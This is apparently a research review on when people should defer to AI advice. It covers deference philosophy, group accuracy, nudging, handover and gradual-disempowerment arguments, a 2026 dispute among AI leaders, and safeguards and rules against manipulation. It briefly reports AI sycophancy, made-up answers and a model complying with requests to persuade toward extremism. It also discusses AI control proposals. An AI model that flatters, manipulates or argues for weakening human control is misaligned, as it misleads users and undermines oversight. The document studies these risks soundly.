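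People's general opinions of AI don't reliably predict who uses it. Americans under 30 are among the most frequent users of chatbots, and they are also more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society and them personally. Gottfried and colleagues also found that about three in ten adults say chatbots help keep them informed, while 5% say chatbots hurt them in this respect. But people who have accepted a false answer don't know it is false, so they may feel better informed when they are not, as participants did in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

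The surveys' closest measure of whether people check what they read is a question about how often they click through to the original news source. In 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all. Dividing 4 by 9 suggests that about 44% of those users always or often click through, although rounding means the true share could be from about 37% to 53%.

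Chatbot users may click through for reasons other than checking the news. About half of those who click through say they want more detail, though they are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. A third of people who use chatbots for news also ask the chatbot how reliable a source is, so they rely partly on a system whose own answers may need checking. Some answers also give users little to click on. Only 30% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

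The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember how often they click on links, or give the answer that makes them look careful. Stated distrust is no better a sign of caution, as Landes and colleagues found with moral advice. The Reuters Institute also found that, across countries, trust and use are much less closely correlated for social media than for chatbots, probably because people often come across news on social media while doing something else. A better test would be to ask people how often they check a chatbot's answers and then, with their consent, compare what they say with the links they open.

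## When deferring to an AI is reasonable, for a person and for a society

Surveys can estimate how often people check a chatbot's answers, but not how often they should. Most patients take a pharmacist's word about a dose without reading the clinical trials, and few people would call that careless. Philosophers have long debated when people should replace their own judgment with an expert's, and several have extended the debate to AI. The answer may differ for a person and a society, because advice can make each individual more accurate while making the group less accurate.

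### The track-record argument

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strict form of deference called *preemption*. Once you recognise someone as an authority on a subject, their answer should replace your own reasons for and against it, and you should not weigh the two together. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out a version of this view for machines, along with the track-record argument that supports it:

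1. The source is right more often than you are on questions of this kind.
2. If you always adopt its answer, you will be right as often as it is.
3. If you sometimes overrule it, you will usually be overruling a right answer.
4. So you will do best by adopting its answers and setting your own reasons aside.

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of two-option questions, a user working alone is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI is right and the user wrong on 28.5% of the questions (0.95 × 0.30), and the user is right and the AI wrong on 3.5% (0.05 × 0.70). If the user always follows the AI, she scores 95%. If she keeps her own answer in a random quarter of their disagreements, she gains a quarter of the 3.5 points and loses a quarter of the 28.5, so her score falls to about 89%.

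She should still overrule the AI when she has good enough evidence. Before she considers that evidence, the odds that the AI is right are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Her evidence then changes them:

odds that the AI is right = 19 ÷ (how many times likelier her evidence is if the AI is wrong than if it is right)

She should overrule the AI only when the odds that it is right fall below even, so her evidence must be more than 19 times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. Her own contrary hunch is far too weak. Since she is right 70% of the time, the hunch is only about 2.3 times as likely if the AI is wrong (0.70 ÷ 0.30), which leaves the odds at about 8 to 1 in the AI's favour. But suppose a chatbot tells the woman who is thinking of leaving her job that her notice period is one month, and her contract gives three. If the chatbot were right, a current contract would almost never give three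 months, so she should believe the contract.

Strictly speaking, this sum departs from preemption, because it weighs the AI's answer against other evidence. A defender of preemption could reply that people are bad at judging when their evidence is strong enough. On the misleading questions that Jones and colleagues used, even people who felt sure were often wrong. Someone who badly overrates their hunches would do better by always deferring to the AI.

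A bigger difficulty is that 95% is an average. An AI that is right on 99% of routine questions and 59% of unusual ones is right 95% of the time overall if a user asks nine routine questions for every unusual one. Overruling it takes evidence of 99 to 1 on a routine question but only about 1.4 to 1 on an unusual one, where even the 70% hunch would be enough. A user who knows only the average will trust the AI too little on routine questions and far too much on unusual ones.

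### Objections to preemption

Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine. One objection is that an authority may not have considered something the layperson knows. Users may assume that an AI has already taken their reasons into account, because it has an impressive record and they can't follow its reasoning.

Another objection is that some people have learned to trust the wrong authorities, for example from the community they grew up in. If they let those authorities replace their own reasons, they have no way left to notice the mistake. Human experts give at least some warning signs, such as hesitation or self-contradiction. Lange thinks AI systems lack these signs and can also shape what else their users see.

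Preemption can also leave people with a belief and no grounds for it. Lange gives the example of a doctor who sets aside their own medical reasoning and adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case it depended on.

These objections fit a program that labels X-rays better than they fit a chatbot, which will give reasons at length and often adds caveats. Those reasons are a weak safeguard, though, because people often follow wrong answers that come with a confident explanation, as they did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Opacity is also a weaker objection than it seems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, because they could see that it worked. Opacity matters most when conditions change, because nobody can then tell whether the system's past record still applies.

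### The total-evidence view

Lange's alternative is a *total-evidence view*, in which the AI's answer is one weighty reason among others. The user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations. The examples and last column in this table apply the rule to ordinary users, whom Lange says little about.

| When to withhold deference | Example | Could an ordinary user tell? |
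|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable | Someone uses a program tested on chest X-rays to read a knee | Seldom, because a general-purpose chatbot has no clear area |
| There are signs of bias or repeated errors | A chatbot keeps giving rules from the wrong country | Seldom, unless someone tells them the right answers |
| A comparably reliable source disagrees | An employment lawyer gives a different notice period | Often, if they can reach such a source |
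| The user has evidence that the AI probably did not consider | The contract is in a drawer | Often, when the question is about their own life |

Ordinary users could therefore apply about half of the rule. They are least able to judge the AI's general reliability, since people seldom recognise a bad adviser without feedback. Asking a second chatbot helps less than asking a lawyer, because the two chatbots may make the same errors. Lange also suggests that a user who has a reason the AI overlooked can raise it and ask for a new assessment. But raising it may reveal which answer the user hopes for, and a sycophantic chatbot may simply give that answer.

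A simpler test that most people could use is to compare the effort of checking an answer with the harm a mistake would do. If an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and a two-minute check would certainly catch the error, checking is worthwhile whenever the error would waste more than 40 minutes (2 ÷ 0.05). By this standard, it makes sense to accept a chatbot's answer on how long to boil an egg, but to look up a notice period before resigning. The test still requires a guess at how often the chatbot is wrong, but a rough guess is enough when the stakes are clearly high or clearly low.

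Lange claims several advantages for the total-evidence view. Experts who must watch for exceptions have to stay engaged, which should slow the loss of their skills. The view also supports human oversight without relying on moral or political values, because someone has to notice when an exception applies. And it explains why distrusting an AI can be rational when nobody has shown that it is reliable. The claim about skills is the weakest, because telling people to stay alert does not make them practise, and an expert who agrees with the AI hundreds of times in a row may stop looking for exceptions.

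The rule is also closer to preemption than its name suggests, because the user defers in all but the four situations. Preemption and the total-evidence view usually lead to the same decision, and they differ most when a user has good evidence of their own. Lange concludes that few current AI systems qualify for this default deference, because developers would have to show sustained accuracy, keep checking it and give users a way to spot failures. Narrow medical-imaging programs that have passed rigorous clinical tests come close. Making deference reasonable is therefore mostly up to the people who build and test these systems.

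### Can a machine be an authority?

Both views assume that an AI can be an *epistemic authority*, a source whose answers deserve special weight. Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, under which authority is relative to a person, a subject and a goal. The source must be much better placed than that person to find the answer, and able and prepared to help them, and the person must correctly believe this. A chatbot might therefore be an authority on French grammar for a beginner but not for a translator. An expert, by contrast, must know more about the subject than most people do, so a source can be an authority for many people without being an expert.

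Some philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to communicate reasons for them, which would exclude chatbots if they have no beliefs. Others, such as Rico Hauswald, require only that the source be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. Lange sides with Hauswald, partly because AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, so a definition that excludes them must be wrong. This argument is weak, because kings once relied on astrologers in much the same way, and that did not make astrologers authorities on the future. A measured record of accuracy is a much better reason to count an AI as an authority.

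In 2026 Boisseau argued against the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the analogy was meant to prove only that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that an AI could be both a scientific instrument and an expert, two categories that philosophers usually keep apart. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, describes a similar proposal by the philosopher Freiman, who treats beliefs from a chatbot as a third kind. They differ from beliefs based on another person's word because no human is the source, and from beliefs based on an instrument because the content arrives in ordinary language.

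These classifications matter in practice because they affect which questions people ask. People ask whether a thermometer is accurate, but with a financial adviser they also ask whether the adviser is honest and who pays the commission. Both sets of questions apply to a chatbot, because it may make errors and its operator may have told it to favour a product, as Sabour and colleagues did in their experiment.

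#### Trust and autonomy

Bracker and van Woudenberg begin with Kant's instruction to use one's own reason and ask whether people should want to follow it to the letter. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which leaves room for well-placed trust, but they also expect people to form their beliefs conscientiously. On this account, the woman who is thinking of leaving her job keeps most of her autonomy if she accepts the chatbot's answer about her notice period because she has found the chatbot reliable on employment law, but less if she accepts the answer because it sounded confident.

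Coeckelbergh is more worried about the conditions in which people form beliefs. He adapts another philosopher's example of Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and later learns that science does not support what she was taught. AI could make it harder for her to change her mind, even though she remains free to do so. A propagandist could use it to target her, or a feed could surround her with people who share her old views. AI might also keep showing her statistics that link skin colour with success in her society without explaining the causes.

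The example shows how someone can lose some control over their beliefs without losing any formal freedom, but not how often this happens. On Facebook in 2020, extreme echo chambers were fairly uncommon. Chatbots have also talked people out of conspiracy theories, so a conversation with one might help Claire revise her beliefs.

### When everyone follows the same adviser

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out what happens when many people judge the same question and the majority decides. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least 51 of them are right, and so that the majority is right, is about 98%. Because they make their mistakes independently, more than half of them are unlikely to be wrong at once.

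If everyone has the same adviser, which is right 90% of the time, then by the track-record argument each person should follow it, because doing so raises their own accuracy from 60% to 90%. But if they all follow it, they all vote the same way, and the majority is wrong on one question in ten instead of about one in fifty.

Fairly little deference is enough to cause most of this loss.

| How the 101 people vote | Chance that the majority is right |
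|---|---|
| Everyone judges independently | 98% |
| 17 follow the adviser, 84 judge independently | 95% |
| 34 follow the adviser, 67 judge independently | 90% |
| Everyone follows the adviser | 90% |
| Everyone judges independently, and the adviser's answer counts as six extra votes | 99% |

When a third of the group follows the adviser, the rest can almost never outvote its mistakes, even though they still think for themselves. The last row applies the total-evidence view to a group. The adviser's answer carries more weight than any one person's and improves the group's result, but only because people form their own opinions before they hear it.

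The model exaggerates the loss in several ways. Real voters read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their errors aren't independent, and a real majority would be right less than 98% of the time. If each person had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and deferring to the adviser would improve the result. An adviser that was right 99% of the time would also beat the independent majority. And people don't all use one chatbot, though Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, points out that models may behave very similarly when companies train them on the same data.

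The loss also occurs only where people pool their judgments. If 101 people each ask about their own notice period, they aren't making a group decision, and it is better for about 91 of them to be right than 61. The danger arises in elections, juries, scientific debates and other settings where a group relies on some members to catch what the rest have missed.

#### Losing the ability to adapt

Condorcet's calculation covers a single decision. Koralus is more concerned with how societies learn over time. Scientific knowledge and most prices come from many people trying different things and responding to one another's successes and failures, rather than from a central authority. Koralus values this process of adjustment above its results at any given moment, because the world keeps changing. If everyone acted on the same good advice, the harm might not appear for years, until circumstances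 changed and few people had tried anything else. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* makes a similar point about societies in which too many people follow a single decision rule.

This worry is serious for uniform advice but weaker for deference in general. Science depends on deference, since no researcher can repeat every experiment they cite. Researchers still correct errors because they trust different colleagues and some of them check results. A widely used AI could fit into such a system if enough people had the skill to test its answers and kept doing so.

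### AI and nudging

Koralus applies this argument to *nudges*, which steer people without removing any option. The standard example is enrolling staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus sees a dilemma in using AI for such decisions. People who refuse its help may find modern life too complicated to act effectively, which he calls a loss of agency. But if people accept help that others have designed to steer them, they may stop governing themselves, which he calls a loss of autonomy. He borrows the phrase "autocomplete for life" for this second outcome.

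The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudging with the economist Richard Thaler, argues that nudges are unavoidable because every choice has to be presented in some way. A pension scheme must have some default, and even forcing people to choose burdens them. Koralus replies that people would make many choices the same way however the options were worded. He also compares Sunstein's claim to calling the Amazon rainforest garden architecture. A layout that nobody planned is different from one that an official designed to produce a result.

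Sunstein also suggests that AI could improve nudges by fitting them to each person. Warning labels on sugary drinks, for instance, have little effect on people with poor self-control, whom the labels are supposed to help, and annoy people who don't need them. But personal nudges are much harder for the public to inspect, because users who are each steered differently don't have a shared experience to discuss, such as a label everyone sees. Koralus expects a general notice that the system "may contain nudges" to be as useless as a cookie banner.

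His other objections concern scale. An employer chooses a pension default once, but an AI could frame thousands of a person's decisions. Each nudge depends on a model of how the world works, and people who always rely on that model when they choose have fewer chances to discover where it is wrong. People also learn what they value partly by making decisions, so the AI could gradually change the standards they use to judge its advice. Centrally set criteria would attract abuse too, just as companies already pay specialists to get their products into ChatGPT's answers.

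Koralus's own sources weaken his case for concern a little. He cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If nudges hardly work, AI versions may not work much better. In the persuasion experiments, information about the individual user added little to the effect. Defaults may be an exception, since they work mostly by saving people the trouble of choosing, and many people want an AI to save them trouble. Koralus would prefer AI systems that help users reason by asking questions, as Socrates did. That seems useful for someone deciding whether to leave a job, but not for someone who only wants to know their notice period.

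### The case for letting AI decide

When an AI only gives advice, a person still makes the final decision. Some people would go further and let AI systems make important decisions themselves. Driving is the most persuasive example, because if self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, more people will die if we insist on a human at the wheel.

The Cosmos Institute opposes this kind of deference but gives a fair account of how supporters could extend the argument for it. People respond more to one identifiable victim than to thousands of statistical ones, and they neglect future generations. Their moral intuitions developed in small groups and may be a poor guide to global problems. They struggle to coordinate on threats such as climate change, where each country gains by leaving the effort to others. They also fail by their own standards, for example by eating and drinking more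 than they mean to. If an AI could do better in all these respects, every refusal to let it decide would harm someone, and preferring human choice would begin to look like indifference to that harm.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes perhaps the boldest version of the case for deferring to AI, from the writer Scott Alexander. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully *aligned*, meaning that its aims were good for them, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". People in the field call this position "handoverism".

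The Cosmos Institute's main reply is that a good life is more than a set of good outcomes. People develop by making choices and living with the results, and a parent's obligations to a child lose their character if a machine works out how to meet them. This argument has little force against self-driving cars, because hardly anyone values the chance to make their own driving mistakes, but much more against an AI that chooses people's careers or spouses. The institute also argues that supporters of handover contradict themselves when they say humans have almost no idea what the best future looks like, yet are confident enough about it to choose the rule by which an AI should pursue it.

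The track-record argument does not support a complete handover. It relies on many past cases in which someone could check whether the source was right. Self-driving cars can build up such a record, because people agree on what a crash is and can count crashes. There is no comparable record for an AI that governs a society, and citizens disagree about what would count as governing well. Handing over everything would be a single trial that might be impossible to undo. Teslo asks how people could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and what role the consent of most of humanity would have. A supporter could answer that trust might grow step by step, from cars to hospitals to budgets. That would be far better, but success at running hospitals is limited evidence of how an AI would behave once nobody could remove it.

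### Gradual disempowerment

A society might also lose control without ever deciding to give it up. This is the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They use the word for the position of humanity as a whole, unlike Sharma and colleagues, whose "situational disempowerment" concerns one person's beliefs and actions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
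2. AI systems become cheaper or better than people in more and more of these roles. Competition punishes any company or country that holds back.
3. As institutions come to depend less on people, they have less reason to respond to what people want.
4. Losses in one area make others harder to defend. A company that earns its money with AI can lobby the government, for example, and AI-made media can change what voters ask for.

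This can happen without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Many political scientists think these states face less pressure to listen to their citizens because they need little tax from them.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a related fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He worries that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that run these fields will have become too complicated. People could then keep all their formal rights to decide without understanding what they were deciding.

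There are good objections to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Pensioners in rich democracies do fairly well, although no employer needs them, because they vote and own property. Citizens could keep their votes and property, tax the profits of AI, and use their own AI systems to watch the government. Countries can also resist competitive pressure, as they did when they restricted human cloning and atmospheric nuclear tests. If AI systems are trustworthy, people can ask them whether humans are losing control and what to do about it.

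None of these objections is decisive. Pensioners live in societies that still need their children to work, so their example is weak evidence about a society that needs nobody's work. A vote protects people only while those in power have to respect it. An adviser that warns of danger helps only if people can act on the warning before competition makes that too difficult. The argument is better at describing how people could lose control than at establishing how likely this is or how long it would take, which nobody has measured. The evidence that people follow chatbots' advice in their own lives makes the early steps easier to imagine, but it does not show that institutions would stop responding to people.

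One practical response is to decide in advance which parts of a decision an AI may take over. Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026) presents legal scholar Mauro Zamboni's framework for doing this in lawmaking. Zamboni separates gathering and analysing knowledge from legislative judgment, which belongs to people with democratic authority. This boundary may be hard to maintain, because whoever summarises ten thousand pages of evidence for a parliament has a lot of influence over the vote.

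### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about where this boundary should lie. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions.

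Mills connected this view with remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans, perhaps on the basis of human values. Mills also quoted him as saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions.

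Executives at rival companies had been arguing for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had published *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture and marked as his own view. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation of the title: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball urged his audience to reject that intuition.

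Amodei responded on the day the report appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought that automating such tasks would often save lives, but that companies might need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its successors with too little supervision. Anthropic also told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

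He then accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its reporting.

#### Weighing the two sides

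Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks accounts for some of the remarks that Mills collected. Letting a car drive itself is compatible with opposing government by AI. The distinction is harder to reconcile with an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward, since distributing a society's resources is a large part of governing it. However, he offered this economy only as one possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address the earlier remarks. His denial also does not contradict the report's main claim, which was about what some employees believe.

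Outside observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said publicly. He also objects to the original framing, arguing that anyone who lets an AI write code has already given it some power to decide. Mills had mentioned an Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

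The companies had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time a week earlier, and its rivals gain if customers and politicians see it as the company that wants to give up control. Some AI leaders also told Axios privately that talk of handing over decisions was adding to a public backlash against AI.

Their stated positions are close. Castro reports that Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", the words Amodei used about governance. Both companies are building systems that do more and more work without supervision, and the difficult cases lie between driving a car and running a country. For example, an AI that decides one disability benefit claim is completing a task, but it is doing part of the work of government if it decides all of them and no official still knows how to.

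Mowshowitz thinks the larger problem is that none of the companies has a workable plan for staying in control. He discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to use monitoring and well-behaved AI systems to keep dangerous ones in check. Barak's plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set one. Not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative Mowshowitz considers no worse than handover.

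## Safeguards that have been tested, and rules on manipulation

Many people decide every day whether to follow a chatbot's advice. Researchers have tested several ways to protect people's judgment in these decisions, and companies and lawmakers have written rules against manipulation. A safeguard can change what people think of an AI without changing what they do, so the most useful tests measure both.

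### Labels on AI-written text

The simplest proposal is to tell readers when an AI has written a message. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of this by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues. They showed 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument about a policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They randomly labeled the text as written by an expert AI model or by a human policy expert, and showed some participants no label.

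The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the text was or how likely they were to share it. Inattention can't easily explain this, since 92% of participants said they believed the label they saw. Older people did react more negatively to the AI label than to a label saying a human wrote the text.

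The label described the AI as an expert, so a plain "AI-generated" label might have put more people off. The team also chose issues that were not very polarising and collected the data in 2024. But forewarning did not protect voters in the *Nature* study either.

Disclosure does affect which adviser people say they prefer. In the earlier study of ethical dilemmas, people chose the AI's advice about half as often when they knew its source. A label can therefore lower people's opinion of a source and still leave them open to its arguments. Labels are useful to people who want to avoid AI text altogether, but they do little to protect readers from being persuaded by it.

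### Explanations and evidence

Another approach is to show people why an AI reached its answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage, but it was wrong on half of the claims. Participants could click to read the two documents behind each verdict, then chose either to use the verdict or to "do more research".

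The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three types of explanation.

| Explanation | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened both documents for every claim | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the AI was certain or uncertain | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% | 3.80 |
| Why the AI chose its verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% | 3.88 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% | 3.32 |

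People found the explanations helpful, but they did not significantly change how often people followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong. People who had an explanation also read less of the evidence, so they checked the AI less. With about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in reliance.

The evidence looks more promising. Only three participants never opened a document, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of people clicked on an AI's links. Putting the documents on the same page and allowing up to five minutes for each claim probably helped. Participants used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts overall, about half the rate at which people followed wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, though the tasks were very different. Choosing "do more research" carried no penalty, and participants also chose it for about a quarter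 of the right verdicts. Because everyone could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

Evidence can mislead people too. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. People who do this would be more likely to trust a chatbot that invents figures.

### Answering first

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they get an AI's advice, for example by giving their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most, so a company that competes for users has little reason to adopt them. The benefit was also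 greater for people who enjoy mental effort, who are already the best at resisting wrong advice.

Answering first may also offer less protection against a chatbot that argues. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, all participants answered alone first, but an AI they knew had a good record persuaded most of those who were confident and correct to abandon their answers. The experiments had no comparison group that skipped the first step, so answering first may have helped somewhat.

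Rewards and feedback also made people reject more wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but a chatbot can rarely tell users afterwards whether its advice was right. Warren and colleagues describe another design, *evaluative AI*, in which the system gives evidence for and against each option and recommends none. That might suit the woman who is deciding whether to leave her job, because she would still make the decision herself.

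### Declining to answer

A chatbot could also stay silent when it is likely to be wrong. This would have helped participants in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues, whose AI made up answers about details in films. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether such silence also changes how people treat the advice they do receive.

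The researchers analysed the choices of 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers compared how often each group accepted advice on the last two decisions, when both received it.

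The result depended on how highly people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 most confident participants, those with the selective AI accepted its advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those with the AI that always answered. Among the other 340, acceptance was slightly lower with the selective AI (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

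So abstention changed behaviour, but it isn't clear that it protected people. The AI's advice was always sound, so the study can't show whether the confident group would also have accepted more bad advice. The researchers told participants that the AI would give advice when this was likely to be useful, but it actually abstained at random. They did this to separate people's reaction to silence from any improvement in the advice. But it suggests that a chatbot could win over sceptical users by appearing to hold back when its advice is unlikely to help, whether or not it does.

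### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec*, which describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI introduced a new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which makes human agency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The other four are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, and care.

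Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on how to avoid both flattery and paternalism. The model may tell a user who is about to send an angry email that they might regret it later, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Similarly, it could remind the woman how long her savings would last, but resigning would remain her choice. By default, the model should also approach questions objectively and not guess which opinion the user would like to hear.

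Most of these rules are defaults that users and developers can change, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A person who wants a chatbot to make all their decisions can therefore probably ask it to. Complying would respect their choice, but might leave them less able to make their own decisions a year later. The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier also includes firmer limits, called "red lines", against using its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these have not changed. He criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which gives the model little help with difficult cases.

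OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" these policies. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Spec already prohibited sycophancy. Users' ratings can push a model toward sycophancy, since people tend to approve of replies that flatter or disempower them.

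### How developers test for manipulation

Google treats manipulation as a possible source of severe harm, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) added it to the company's safety framework in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably be expected to contribute to harm on a severe scale. Google would then have to develop safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk was acceptable before releasing the model publicly. Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change.

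The framework lets Google consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, none of them has to improve first. The framework also covers only large-scale harm. An invented hiring deadline that rushes one woman into resigning would fall far below the threshold.

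Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model manipulated people more effectively than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it stayed below the level that would trigger an alert. The tests are based on research by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, which King describes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026). Their nine studies involved more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India and covered subjects such as simulated investments and dietary supplements. Success in one area did not predict success in another, so a reassuring result on supplements is weak evidence about investments or elections.

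Google's threshold concerns how well a model can manipulate people, not whether it will try when asked. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for extreme positions, such as support for radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. The test did not measure whether the arguments would have convinced anyone. Gemini 3 Pro had passed Google's own assessment three months earlier, so a model that passes a test of ability may still help a propagandist.

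In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI assessed three dangerous capabilities: harmful manipulation, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and the Model Spec.

European rules have since made such testing less voluntary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed that chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code.

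### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Its main ban, in Article 5, applies only when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
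3. Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. The company need not have intended it. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. Fines have been possible since August 2025 and can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No authority had announced a fine under the manipulation ban by the end of 2025.

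The third condition may be hard to prove. A transcript can show that a chatbot lied, but not what the user would have done if it had told the truth. Randomised experiments can show this for a group of people, so studies such as Google's could be useful to regulators as well as companies.

The table applies the ban to cases from the research. These are likely readings, since courts have yet to settle where the limits are.

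| Case | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot secretly steers people toward a bad purchase, as in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues | Probably, if they lose a significant amount of money |
| A chatbot slips brief political remarks into conversations about other things, as in the trial by Velez and colleagues | Doubtful, because it is hard to show a changed decision or significant harm |
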